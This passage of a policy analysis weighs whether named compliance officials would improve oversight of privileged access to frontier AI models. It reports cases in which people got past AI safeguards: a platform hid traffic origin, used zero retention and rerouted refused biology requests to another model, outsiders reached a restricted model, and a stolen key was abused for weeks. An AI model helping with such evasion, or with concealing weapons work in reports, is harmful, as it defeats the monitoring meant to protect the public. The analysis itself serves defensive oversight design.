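In a report finished in April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security suggested that biological laboratories consider giving a responsible official the job of protecting "the digital-to-physical frontier", the point at which a design on a computer becomes a real molecule or organism. FedScoop describes the report in *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

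An official for the digital-to-physical frontier would fill a gap in the select agent rules, which depend mainly on what materials a laboratory possesses. Suppose a team uses an AI model to design 40 new proteins and plans to make five of them. A Responsible Official may have no reason to get involved if none of the five is a regulated toxin. Before anyone ordered the DNA, the frontier official could ask which designs the team chose and who screened them.

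The report only suggested that laboratories consider this. It also supported "safe harbor" processes for reporting, which might protect people who disclose a problem. That would address the fear that officials who report a violation are giving evidence against themselves.

### America's Chief AI Officers

The largest group of named AI officials works in the US government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had recommended that federal AI guidance include identifying responsible AI officials. In a March 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept the role, according to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21*. Agencies had 60 days to appoint an officer, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise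 governance strategy*.

The officer's job is both to promote AI and to control its risks. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) directs agencies to identify an officer who will "champion their agency's AI goals" and to remove barriers to adopting AI. It also requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it can't properly reduce those risks.

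The two goals can support each other, since a failed system would embarrass anyone who had championed it. They can also conflict, because an officer whose superiors count how many AI tools the agency has adopted may be reluctant to shut one down. Pernell and her colleagues suspected a similar conflict among bank risk officers.

The memorandum also directs agency heads to delegate accountability for accepting risks to "appropriate officials throughout the agency". This puts decisions closer to people who understand each system, but it also means the Chief AI Officer may not be the person accountable for a particular failure.

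### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, assessing the likely impact, monitoring for harm, training staff and giving people a way to appeal. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and looked at their public lists of AI uses.

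| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring plans and an independent review as unfinished |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Moved a records system out of the high-impact category; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
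| Energy | Moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot out of the high-impact category |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services | Posted no updated list and did not respond |

The deadline seems to have had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs withdrew systems, and the Department of Labor said it would have nothing non-compliant in use. But a completed field on a form shows only that someone reported a safeguard, not how well anyone tested a tool, such as one that helps doctors review colonoscopies.

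The NASA spokesperson's reply suggested that the work was finished, but the agency's own list showed that it wasn't. This is why it helps to have records as well as statements.

Reclassification makes compliance harder to measure. An agency with three high-impact uses, only one of which meets the requirements, has a compliance rate of 33%. If it decides that the other two were never high-impact, its rate rises to 100% without any new safeguards. The decision may still be right. The Energy Department's two uses of Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, might have involved only routine office work, which would not need the same scrutiny as a tool that identifies suspects. To judge whether a reclassification was right, an outside reviewer would have to look at how staff used each system.

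This was a survey by journalists, not an audit, and some agencies may have done work they hadn't published. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the officers, because every agency covered by the rule was supposed to have one, leaving no comparison group. The results still show that requiring an officer did not produce timely compliance everywhere, even though agencies had a year's notice and had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. HHS OIG's 2006 audit of universities found the same pattern.

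GAO has reviewed OMB's guidance but has not measured whether Chief AI Officers improve compliance. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reports that experts convened by GAO identified ten privacy challenges, and that the guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight. For example, the guidance did not clearly explain how agencies should audit AI systems that process sensitive information. It is hard for an officer to run a good audit without knowing what it should cover. Officials at pathogen laboratories had a similar problem with their internal inspections.

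### An official who can waive the rules

Authority usually helps an official enforce the rules, but it can also include the power to waive them. OMB lets agencies waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". Agencies reported few waivers in their 2026 lists. In one case, the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory and reported the waiver to OMB.

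In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security went further by letting its Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including a ban on a particular use, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Outside experts objected.

An exception can be reasonable in an emergency, and it is better for one identifiable person to approve it than for staff to ignore the rule quietly. Investigators would at least know whom to ask. But the department's leaders may press the officer to approve a tool they want. They would have one named person to persuade, who could easily agree by issuing a waiver. Requiring each waiver to be published with its reasons would make such pressure less likely to succeed.

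An agency can also keep its Chief AI Officer but lose the staff who check its AI systems. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning to have a person check what an AI system does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

An officer's duties also depend on which AI uses the rules cover. In August 2026, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said that some uses of AI to help evaluate job applicants probably don't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If an agency accepts that view, its officer has no duty to apply the stricter safeguards to those tools.

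### How Britain applies existing duties

British financial regulators have so far relied on the senior managers they already hold accountable. In 2022, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether they should create a separate responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought the existing rules were enough. The FCA said in 2024 that a firm's use of AI falls under those rules, and that the head of operations will often be responsible for the firm's technology.

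If a bank's AI model wrongly denies loans to thousands of customers, the head of operations may be responsible for the system, the chief risk officer for the controls on it, and the head of lending for the customers. Each must take reasonable steps in their own area, and none can escape that duty by saying the model made the decision.

This avoids appointing an AI official who has a senior title but no power over the loan department. But unless the bank's map of responsibilities is clear, several managers can be involved with a model without any of them being responsible for it. It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps for a system whose decisions even its developer can't fully explain. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to clarify by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers who oversee AI.

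The Abarca case suggests that a manager who accepted an AI company's assurances without testing them might face the same criticism Abarca did over his supplier's letter. But there is no good evidence yet on whether the regime has made banks use AI more safely.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic also has a named official for its own conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Under the version adopted in October 2024, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, approves relevant decisions to train or release models, and receives reports that the company may have broken its commitments. The officer must tell the board about violations that pose a material risk of catastrophe.

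This is a much stronger role than the functional lead at an OpenAI customer, at least on paper. The officer has continuing duties, a say in important decisions and a route to the board. But Anthropic chooses the officer, wrote the policy and can revise it, and has since done so. No regulator approves the appointment, and the policy sets no personal penalty for doing the job badly.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had fallen short of the policy in a few cases, such as finishing one set of tests three days late, and judged that the lapses posed little risk. The company noticed and published these small failures, which counts in the system's favor. But outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the officer, or whether it had other lapses that it didn't disclose.

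### What California and New York require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to submit a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but it doesn't have to include a named official. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the developer for each violation. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, so it relies partly on people the company did not choose to speak for it.

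The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to creating a designated official, because it required a developer's safety plan to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments modeled on California's law. The amendments appear to have replaced that requirement with a duty to describe internal governance.

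Both laws apply to companies that develop frontier models. A hospital, security firm or university that only uses such a model has no duties under either law, even if the developer has given it privileged access. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no results yet show whether developers that chose to name an official followed their frameworks more closely than those that did not.

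## Would a named official strengthen oversight of privileged AI access?

OpenAI's functional lead is the closest role to a Responsible Official in today's access programs, but the two jobs have little in common. The table compares both with the finance chief who certifies a listed company's accounts.

| | Responsible Official | Certifying finance chief | Functional lead at an AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
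| Who vets them | The FBI and the Federal Select Agent Program | The company's board | The customer |
| Authority | Must be able to act for the institution | Runs the finance department | Not specified |
| What they can see | Freezers, inventories, access logs and staff at work | Accounts, internal audits and sub-certifications | Whatever the customer's own tools show |
| Who inspects | Federal inspectors | Outside auditors | Nobody routinely |
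| Records | Inventories and access logs, for at least three years | Accounts and auditors' papers | Usage logs, often for 30 days or not at all |
| Penalty | Fines; the laboratory can lose its registration | Fines, repaid bonuses, and prison for knowing falsehoods | Nothing personal; the customer can lose access |

The lead is the weakest of the three in every row, but some of the gaps would be easy to close. A developer could give the lead authority by adding one sentence to the contract, and could check the lead's qualifications during the application. The penalties also differ less in practice than on paper, because American regulators rarely punish either of the other two personally. Improving the lead's view of what users do would be harder, because it depends on who keeps the records.

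### Who sees what users do

With AI, an outsider often sees more than an official inside the institution does, whereas a Responsible Official who works in a laboratory's building sees far more of the laboratory than a visiting inspector does. Feldman and colleagues point out that the company hosting a model can watch how people interact with it, while a research institution has only a limited view. The institution's advantage is that it knows who its researchers are and what they are supposed to be working on.

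An official who can compare a flagged request with the client's contract can judge whether a test was authorized, but only if someone keeps a record of the request. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and the model's answers out of those logs, but they then become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies. If a chemist misused a model on March 1 and a colleague reported it on April 10, a 30-day log would already be gone. Under zero data retention, the official would have a record to check only if the customer had kept one.

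Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and software can connect them only if the data is stored for a while. Many customers in regulated industries found the retention requirement hard to accept, so Anthropic designed a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever it flags.

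Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so possibly neither Anthropic nor the customer would have a record.

OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. OpenAI can still use the category and severity to decide whether to step in. OpenAI says software projects with zero retention generally have to use this system for the upper tier of Daybreak.

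These arrangements make the customer's official much more important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff." When a developer's employees could read flagged sessions, they might catch what a careless official missed. If only the customer can read them, a problem may go unnoticed when nobody there opens the alert. A customer that holds the only records might also delete them, so a contract should require it to keep them for a set period.

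Anthropic's cybersecurity program, with its general rule that Anthropic retains the data, is an exception for now.

### Cutting off access

A developer can stop further use of a model much faster than a laboratory can recover a pathogen. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer. After the Dugway accident, investigators had to trace potentially live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories.

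A customer's own administrators can also act quickly. OpenAI advises them to allow 10 to 15 minutes for a change in Daybreak settings to take effect. The damage from a stolen or misused account therefore depends mostly on how long it takes someone to notice:

misused sessions = sessions per day × days until someone cuts off access

An intruder who runs 20 sessions a day can run 280 in two weeks if nobody notices, but only 20 if an official notices and cuts off access within a day. So it makes sense to judge an official at an AI customer largely on how quickly they notice and stop intruders. Prevention matters more at a pathogen laboratory, because a vial can't be deactivated remotely the way an AI account can.

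Withdrawing access doesn't retrieve what the model has already produced. An attack program or a protein design may be on someone's laptop, which the developer can't search. The named official might be able to search it, or could at least ask the user's colleagues where the files went.

Withdrawal of access can also be uneven. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version of Mythos after the June order, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off. An organization may have access to several versions through different accounts or cloud providers, and switching off one might leave another running, so someone needs a complete list of them.

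### The Mythos incident in April

After outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The other details come from Bloomberg's account, which The Next Web summarizes in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. According to that account, the group worked out where the model was hosted, used it regularly, and showed a reporter screenshots and a live demonstration.

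The group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on April 7, and Bloomberg's article appeared on April 21. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the users still had access at that point but had not tried any cyberattacks with the model. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not yet confirmed how the group got in or whether the group still had access.

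If Bloomberg's account is right, a named person at the vendor could have helped in some ways and not in others.

| Duty | Could it have prevented the access? | Could it have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a quarterly statement that only approved staff have access | Probably not | Probably not |
| Limit each account to the models its user needs | Probably | Not applicable |
| Check every day which accounts used which models | No | Yes, perhaps to a day or two |
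| Answer the developer's calls and suspend accounts | No | Yes, once someone raised the alarm |

The quarterly statement does badly because the checks are too far apart. If misuse is equally likely to begin on any day, a check every T days will come an average of T/2 days after it starts. The average delay is about 46 days for a quarterly check, 3.5 days for a weekly one and half a day for a daily one. The vendor's official could have signed an honest certificate on March 31, a week before the group got in, and not checked again until the end of June.

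Limiting accounts' access would have been the best protection, but it may have been too much to expect of the vendor. Its staff may not have known about Mythos before Anthropic announced it, so an official there could hardly have kept them away from it. Anthropic was better placed to refuse requests from any account it had not approved for the model. An official at the vendor would have been more useful for the daily check, if the vendor's records showed which model each account was using.

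David Lindner, the security chief at a software company, told Fortune that such a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access at the approved companies. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If, for example, 3,000 people have access and each has a 1-in-5,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. With half as many people, it falls to about 26%. An official may therefore do more good by removing accounts that nobody needs than by lecturing the remaining users about security.

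Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a customer's access key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A careful official might have noticed the unusual traffic. But a system that replaced keys every week, as Anthropic now expects in the lowest tier of its cybersecurity program, would have made the stolen key useless within seven days, even if no one had noticed the traffic.

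### When the institution is unwilling

In the same September 2026 publication, Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. None involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries and does not assert that they intended harm. It banned the accounts, but its filters had stopped only some of the work.

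In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Anthropic's investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Some of the scientists were connected to military institutions. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers also built a way to send sensitive requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, but the operator regained access within days.

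An official at one of these institutions would probably not have stopped the work. Leaders who wanted it done could have appointed someone who agreed with them. An official who objected could have refused to sign, resigned or secretly told the developer, but in some countries exposing a state program would have been dangerous. The official might not even have known what to object to. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

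Reading reports from the laboratory might not help either. In another of the five cases, a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national program told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in the quarterly progress reports. An official would have needed to read the researcher's sessions with Claude, and the researcher could have used an account the official didn't know about.

A requirement to name an official might still make deception harder. Resellers can create accounts under false identities very cheaply, but they would have more trouble inventing a biosafety officer with a professional record, a phone number at a real university and colleagues who can vouch for her. However, Feldman and colleagues warn that a state with enough resources could set up a front institution, and it could give that institution a genuine officer too. So the developer would have to investigate the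 institution and treat the official as only one more thing to check.

The official is more likely to succeed when only one group is unwilling to comply. Suppose a university's leaders want to follow the rules, but a virology laboratory gets tired of waiting for approval and pays a reseller for access. The official could find the payments in the laboratory's expenses, ask the group what it needs and help it apply properly. She would have the leaders' support, which perhaps nobody had at the institutions in Anthropic's cases.

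Anthropic concluded that developers can offer advanced biology capabilities safely only if they verify users and institutions and retain some data. It had an interest in saying so, because customers had been objecting to its retention rule. But the platform that used zero retention to avoid detection is good evidence for the conclusion.

The case also shows a risk that more demanding official channels could push users elsewhere. The platform's developers wanted to please scientists who disliked being blocked, and they had an alternative model ready. Some honest researchers may turn to resellers, or to models with weaker safeguards, if getting approval takes too much time and money.

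### How much one official can read

At a hypothetical company, 200 approved users each start 50 sessions a week. Automated monitoring flags 0.5% of the sessions, and an official needs 15 minutes to review each flag.

200 users × 50 sessions × 0.5% = 50 flags a week

50 flags × 15 minutes = 12.5 hours a week

This is about a third of a full-time job. If the company lets AI agents work on its users' behalf and the number of sessions rises tenfold, the same review takes 125 hours.

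| | People start the sessions | Agents start ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a week | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags a week | 50 | 500 |
| Hours of review | 12.5 | 125 |
| Reviewers, at 25 hours of reading each | 1, part-time | 5 |

The estimate of 25 hours allows for meetings, holidays and time to follow up on anything serious. If the company didn't hire anyone and the official still had only 12.5 hours, she could spend 90 seconds on each flag or review one in ten properly. Either way, she could truthfully say that she had a process for reviewing them.

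Most of the flags would also be false alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 is real misuse and the monitoring catches 90% of it. Only nine of the 500 flags would be real, so she would have to read about 55 to find each one. People who open that many harmless alerts tend to start closing them without much thought.

Better tools could reduce the load considerably by grouping flags from the same job. An agent may open 40 sessions to finish one job, and if the job involves testing a client's network, many of those sessions could raise the same flag. Software could group the 500 flags into perhaps 60 jobs, which would take 20 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Grouping would also help the official notice misuse because, as OpenAI points out, a harmful purpose sometimes becomes clear only when someone looks at several interactions together.

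Another AI model could also sort the flags. If it closed 400 of the 500 and passed on 100, the official would need 25 hours to review them. She should also check a random 5% of the closed flags, because otherwise nobody would know if the sorting model had learned to ignore a type of misuse. That would add 20 flags and five hours. One person with a deputy could manage the total of 30 hours.

To tell whether a flagged test is legitimate, the official would need to see the text of each session and know which person started the agent, which project it belongs to and whether the client gave permission. She would also need a button that suspends the agent, because it may do a great deal of harm while she looks for its owner.

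The burden would be much lighter at a small firm. With five users and no agents, the firm would have 250 sessions and one or two flags a week, which would take about 20 minutes to review.

### What each position makes of this

Supporters of naming an official would say that the new privacy arrangements show why one is needed. Developers now send customers a queue of alerts, and unless someone is responsible for it, each person on the security team can assume that a colleague has opened it. The obvious objection is that naming someone doesn't give them enough time to read 500 flags. Supporters can answer that a named person has a reason to complain about the lack of time, and that the complaint will embarrass managers later if they ignore it.

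Skeptics would expect a named official to improve oversight very little, because filters, user limits and bans work without one. The best fix for the April incident was probably technical, and many large customers would read the alerts anyway. Anthropic developed its new system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and such banks already watch their staff for insider threats. The best reply is that software can't tell whether a client agreed to a test or where a researcher sent a design. A developer that can't read the sessions also has to trust someone at the customer to read them.

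People who hold the conditional view would say that the functional lead described in OpenAI's terms will probably change little, but the same person could do a lot if given time, records and the power to suspend users. If they wrote these conditions into the contract beforehand, they could no longer explain away a failure by citing a condition that was missing.

The skeptics seem right about large banks, which already have compliance staff, and about institutions that want to deceive the developer. Supporters have a better case for organizations such as a university department or a growing security firm, where people are willing to follow the rules but nobody has been doing the compliance work.

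### A duty with the missing parts

A contract could turn the five conditions into terms that a developer is able to check.

| Condition | What the contract would require | How the developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The official or a deputy can suspend any user or agent, at any hour, without permission | Call unannounced and ask for the suspension of a test account within an hour |
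| Sight | The official sees every alert within a day and can read the sessions behind it; the customer keeps flagged sessions for a year | Plant an alert and ask for the record later |
| Independence | The official doesn't report to the head of the team that uses the model, and can contact the developer directly | Ask the official privately; require an explanation when the customer replaces one |
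| Inspection | An outside reviewer examines the customer's oversight every two years | Choose the reviewer instead of letting the customer do so |
| Penalty | Neglect leads to extra checks or a pause in access; anyone who knowingly signs a false statement can't serve as an official again | Compare signed statements with usage records |

Every three months, the official would sign a statement of what she had checked and how, not a guarantee that nobody had misused the model. She should also accept the job in writing.

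The contract should protect honest reports. If the official discovers a violation and tells the developer within 24 hours, neither she nor the customer should be penalized for the violation, or for an earlier statement she had good reason to believe. The developer could still act if the same problem kept recurring or if she had signed without checking anything.

Banning an official from serving again could end their career, so it would need care. A ban would also work only if developers shared the names of banned officials, as Feldman and colleagues propose for users and institutions. Feldman and colleagues also want a person to review the facts before anyone loses access. An official should have the same protection, and a right to appeal.

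Keeping flagged sessions for a year is also risky, because they may contain working attack code or confidential research that a thief would value. The customer should encrypt them and limit who can open them.

The official could work remotely, unlike a Responsible Official, who must be on site, because a phone and a secure connection are enough to suspend an account.

### What it would cost a small organization

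Much of the work takes about the same time at any organization. The official has to check the account list, train staff, write the quarterly statement and take part in exercises. Suppose these duties take 3 hours a week at the five-person firm and 7.5 hours at the company with 200 users, and that an hour of the official's time costs $80.

| | 5 users | 200 users |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flags | 0.3 hours a week | 12.5 hours a week |
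| Other duties | 3 hours a week | 7.5 hours a week |
| Cost over 50 weeks | about $13,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost per user | about $2,600 | $400 |

The small firm would pay more than six times as much per user. It would also struggle to meet the independence condition, because everyone there may work for the same founder, who probably runs the tests herself. The deputy covering nights and holidays would be one of the other four people.

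Ten such firms could share one official, whose duties would add up to about 33 hours a week. The select agent rules do not allow one person to serve two institutions, but part of the reason for having an official nearby is that pathogens are physical. A shared official would be more independent than any employee of a five-person firm and would see more kinds of problems. But the firms may compete with each other, and they would have to trust her with their clients' secrets. An official who depends on small fees from ten firms might also be reluctant to upset any of them, so it would be better if the developer or a trade association hired her.

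Developers could also require less where the risk is lower. A firm that uses a model only to find flaws in its own code might need just a contact person and a yearly check of its accounts. The full requirements would apply to organizations that attack other people's systems with permission or work on dangerous biology.

### How to test the duty

Developers are unusually well placed to test whether this would work because they can introduce a duty to some customers before others, in random order. Congress, by contrast, imposed certification on every listed company at about the same time.

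Suppose a developer has 120 organizations in its access program and divides them at random into four groups of 30.

| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No duty | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| B | No duty | No duty | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| C | No duty | No duty | No duty | Duty | Duty |
| D | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | Duty |

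Every customer eventually gets the duty, which makes the delay easier to justify. From month 4 to month 12, the developer can compare customers that have the duty with those that don't yet. A famous hacking case in month 8, for example, should affect both groups.

All 120 customers should get the same alert tools from the start. When a group's turn comes, half of its members, again chosen at random, would name an official with no new powers, and the other half would adopt the full duty. This would separate the effect of the title from the effect of the authority, independence and penalties that the full duty adds. It would also show how well customers do with good tools and no named official, which is the comparison skeptics want.

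The developer would measure the results by staging exercises. An approved account might start making requests that don't fit its project, such as probing a dummy network that the developer built for the exercise. A senior manager and the account's owner would agree to this beforehand. Other staff would know that exercises take place but not when, and nobody would lose their job for missing one. The requests should look suspicious without producing anything dangerous.

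The developer knows the true number of planted exercises, unlike the number of real violations. If it plants 20 and the organization reports four, the organization has missed 16.

The developer should also measure how quickly customers respond, but average times can mislead because they leave out exercises that customers never report. Suppose customers without the duty report three of ten exercises, typically after four hours, while customers with it report eight of ten, typically after nine. The second group's times are longer because its officials found some of the harder cases, but a comparison of times alone would suggest that the duty slows people down. A better main measure is the share of all exercises that customers report within 24 hours. If every report came within a day, that share would be 30% for the first group and 80% for the second.

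With one exercise per customer in each period, there would be 600 exercises, half of them at customers with the duty. That should be enough to detect an improvement of roughly 20 percentage points in this share, but not an improvement of 5 points. Detecting smaller improvements would require more customers or more exercises, and too many exercises would annoy people and lead them to suspect that every alert is a drill.

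Before the trial begins, the developer should publish its main measure, its method of analysis and the smallest improvement it would consider worthwhile. It should also record the drawbacks, including false alarms, hours of legitimate work lost to suspensions, time spent by officials and the number of small customers that leave. An official who suspended everyone at the first sign of trouble would report exercises very quickly but make the model nearly useless.

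If supporters are right, customers with either version of the duty should do better than those with tools alone. If the skeptics are right, neither version should make much difference. If the conditional view is right, only the full duty should clearly help. Another possible result is that officials with the full duty catch more exercises but report fewer real violations because they fear the penalty. The developer could check for this by comparing the officials' reports with its own usage records, where it has them.

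An independent organization should hold the list of exercises and analyze the results, because the developer has an interest in telling governments that its program is safe. The trial also has to include customers who would not have volunteered, and the developer could arrange this by putting the duty in every contract. But the trial could not include people like the platform's operators in the chikungunya case, who never applied for an access program and would have lied if they had.
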